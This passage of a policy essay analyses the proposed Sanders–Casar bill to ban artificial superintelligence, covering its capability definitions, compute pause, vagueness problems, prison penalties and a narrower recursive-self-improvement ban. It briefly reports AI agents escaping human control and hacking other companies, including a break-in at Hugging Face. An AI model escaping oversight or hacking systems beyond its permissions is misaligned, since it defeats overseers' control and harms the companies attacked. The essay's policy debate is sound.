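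The bill has not become law. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies have endorsed it. It will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

### What the bill would forbid

According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or in most domains, or if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An official summary from three weeks earlier, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks or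 that somebody could easily modify to do so.

The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six of these. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

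The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of these traits. The ban would cover use inside a company, so it would avoid the European dispute over unreleased models.

The pause would begin at once and apply to systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before release. The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

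While the pause lasts, the bill is in effect a compute cap ten times as high as the one in the MIRI draft. Because the pause has no end date, a few senators could prolong it by delaying the department's appointments. Senate opponents kept the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau without a director for more than five months after it opened in 2011. An administration that disliked the pause could instead rush out weak rules to end it.

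### Which humans, and which tasks?

Suppose officials test a model on 100 tasks, and it beats a typical adult at 80 of them and the best specialists at 30. The model is superintelligent if "human performance" means the typical adult's, but not if it means the specialists'. If the officials add 60 tasks that the model fails, it beats the typical adult at only half of the 160 tasks and is not superintelligent by either standard.

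In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, calls the proposal naive about benchmarks and warns that authoritarians could manipulate the rules. For example, an administration could choose tasks that would shut down a company it disliked and spare one it favored.

The difference between matching people and beating them also matters. Sanders and Casar announced the bill on the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president said could qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Under the summary's "match or exceed" wording, a prosecutor could have quoted that remark in court as evidence that Astra matches people, but it would be weaker evidence that Astra beats them at most tasks.

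The problem with the second definition is that nobody can safely demonstrate that a system could destroy humanity. A year before the bill, the lawyer Katalina Hernández argued in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025) that a ban on whatever leads to extinction is useless, since it applies only once nobody is left to enforce it. The bill is somewhat better because it bans the ability to cause extinction and so can apply beforehand, but the clearest proof of that ability would still be its use.

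Hernández recommends banning specific precursors, as nuclear agreements do, and cites their thresholds of 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The Sanders–Casar bill names specific abilities as precursors but sets no thresholds for them. Inspectors can measure plutonium by weight. The bill needs a comparable way to tell when a model deceives people well enough to be dangerous, since almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie.

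In an earlier post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, TsviBT asked whether vague definitions matter, given that courts use them all the time. Hernández replies that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial but might not survive a wrong decision about AGI. That is true, but companies can design around precise limits, as Nvidia's engineers did when they designed chips to fall just below the published export limits. A company might stay much further below a limit if it did not know exactly where the limit was and its executives could go to prison for crossing it.

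American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down, for this reason, part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk of physical injury". A trait that "could lead to" superintelligence is at least as hard to identify. The list of six would help the government defend the ban, especially if judges treated it as complete.

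### Models already on sale

Del Schlangen argues in Reason that the bill would outlaw AI that leading developers already have. When Sanders and Casar introduced it, they said current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned capabilities, and the ban covers possession as well as development.

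This argument is largely right. OpenAI's agents showed the second ability when they broke into Hugging Face in July. The first is easier to dispute, because a developer could say that its model automates many research tasks but not the whole "process" of research, and courts often resolve real doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favor. But the definition also covers models that "accelerate" research, and Reason notes that METR attributes most of a recent doubling of Anthropic's rate of progress to the use of AI in research.

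Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and mentioned medical breakthroughs. The ban would probably not cover a program that only predicts protein shapes. It would cover the general-purpose models that millions of people use, unless their developers could remove the forbidden abilities. People who had downloaded a capable open model could also be prosecuted for possessing it, which Congress seems unlikely to want. If the sponsors don't intend these results, they should explicitly exempt existing models or give owners time to comply.

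### When would a developer find out?

Developers can only roughly forecast a model's abilities before training it. Suppose a developer expects a model to beat human experts at 40 of 100 tasks, and a third of such forecasts miss by more than 10 tasks. If the errors are equally likely in either direction, the model has about a one-in-six chance of beating the experts at more than half the tasks, which would make it illegal.

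The bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in American law usually means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A one-in-six chance of building superintelligence could well qualify, so the ban might deter a careful developer before training, even though nobody could yet apply the definition to the model. It might also discourage less careful developers from recording their forecasts.

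A hypothetical example helps compare the different bans. In January, a developer plans a model with 200 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens. Training will take 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula and cost about $34 million in 2024 prices. The model has 100 ordinary layers and writes out its reasoning in readable text. Training ends in July. In August, testers find that it can design, run and interpret AI experiments without help.

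| Rule | Is the model legal? | When the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP | No | January, from the planned size |
| Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP | Yes | January, from the planned size |
| A limit of 50,000 on opaque serial depth | Yes | January, from the design |
| Sanders–Casar bill, during the pause | No | January, from the planned size |
| Sanders–Casar bill, after the pause | No | August, from testing |

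A ban on long-term planning agents would fall somewhere in between. If the developer could tell what the definition meant, it would know whether the ban covered its model when it decided what to reward during training.

The two rules that allow the model would let a system that can do AI research by itself go on sale. Only the capability ban prohibits it, and somebody could have copied the model by the time the ban is applied. The developer might not learn of the ability until after August, if the testers missed it and a customer discovered it by connecting the model to better tools.

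The department could review the plans in January, but its forecast would be no better than the developer's. Early intervention under the bill therefore depends on the compute threshold. A strict department could keep something like the pause in place by refusing to approve large training runs.

The August discovery also creates a legal problem, because the developer now possesses a forbidden system and its own test results are evidence against it. A sensible version of the law would protect a developer that stopped work and reported the result immediately. Without that protection, the developer's lawyers might recommend less testing as the safest course.

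### Prison instead of a fine

Hernández predicted that a ban on AGI would probably copy the EU's AI Act and rely on fines, which companies would treat as a cost of doing business. She compares this to tax avoidance, in which large companies obey the letter of the law but avoid most of the tax it was meant to collect. Sanders and Casar chose much harsher penalties. Individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as for deliberate violations of the chip export controls. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which the trade publication MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

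When a company dissolves, its owners normally keep whatever remains after it sells its assets and pays its debts, so dissolution deters less than losing everything would. In the earlier example of a firm worth $1.75 trillion with a possible payoff of $500 billion, losing everything would deter the firm only if the authorities caught at least 22 percent of violations. If the owners got back half the firm's value, the authorities would have to catch 36 percent. A buyer could also acquire the chips and hire the staff, so the work could continue.

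Prison is a stronger deterrent than a fine, because a company can pay an executive's fine but can't serve the sentence. The threat of prison may deter employees even more than executives. A founder might risk prison for hundreds of billions of dollars or a place in history, but a salaried engineer has much less to gain. A 5 percent chance of a 20-year sentence amounts to an expected year in prison. Large training runs need many such engineers, and any of them could report the project or refuse to take part.

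A prosecutor would still have to prove the case beyond a reasonable doubt, including that the defendant knew about the risk. The main evidence under a compute cap would be chip records, whereas under this bill experts would argue in front of a jury about whether a model's abilities could lead to superintelligence. A company with good lawyers would have a reasonable chance of winning, and long prison sentences would do little to deter companies if convictions were unlikely.

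Enforcement would also depend on the president, who oversees federal prosecutors and can pardon federal crimes. President Trump told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", which suggests he may be reluctant to jail the people who build it.

### A permanent ban in one country

The sponsors argue that AI companies are losing control of their products and have not kept their promises to stop. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites recent cases in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped human control and hacked other companies. It adds that all three had said they would halt or delay development if their safeguards fell behind. Casar said the most advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck", and that no other industry sets its own limits based on how much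 risk it is willing to take.

These are strong reasons for a binding pause but weaker reasons for a permanent ban. The companies promised to wait until they had adequate safeguards, and a law that enforced that promise would let them continue once they had them.

Marcus makes a similar distinction. He says a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI as too broad and "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". He has supported a federal AI agency since 2023, and prefers wording by Aguirre that would let companies build more capable systems once they had shown an independent authority, with high assurance, that they could control them. That would give companies a reason to do the safety research, whereas under the bill even a company that had learned to control such systems would have to wait for Congress to change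 the law.

Marcus is right about the incentive, but the practical difference could be small for years because nobody can currently provide such assurance for superintelligence. The choice between the two versions depends mostly on whether one trusts an agency to resist pressure from companies that say they have succeeded. A supporter of the ban could reasonably prefer to leave that decision to Congress, since Congress can repeal a "permanent" law whenever it has the votes.

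His objection to acting alone is harder to answer. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls, but the American pause would take effect regardless of what other countries do. MIRI estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up within about six months. Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping. The United States might be more convincing in those talks if it had already paused, but it would also have given up some of its bargaining power.

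### Banning AI that improves AI

Casar now also wants a narrower law. In November he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He told a podcast that a "skinny bill" to stop it until people had better control would be a priority in the next Congress and might attract Republican votes. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* recommends a special committee of both chambers to deal with the same danger.

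In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI made a similar proposal in 2024. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, would prohibit superintelligence as well as AI that can break out of its environment or improve other AI.

When asked how his narrower ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. A definition will be difficult to write because AI already produces most of the code at leading developers. A ban on any AI that helps improve AI would prohibit ordinary programming tools, but one that applied only when no human was involved would be easy to avoid, since a company could pay someone to click "approve" before each experiment.

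A workable law would need to fall between these, perhaps by limiting how much research AI agents may do before a person reviews it. Such a limit would regulate how a company works, which the company knows at the time, so developers would not have to guess what a future model will be able to do. To enforce it, inspectors would have to read the company's research logs, since chip records alone would not help much.
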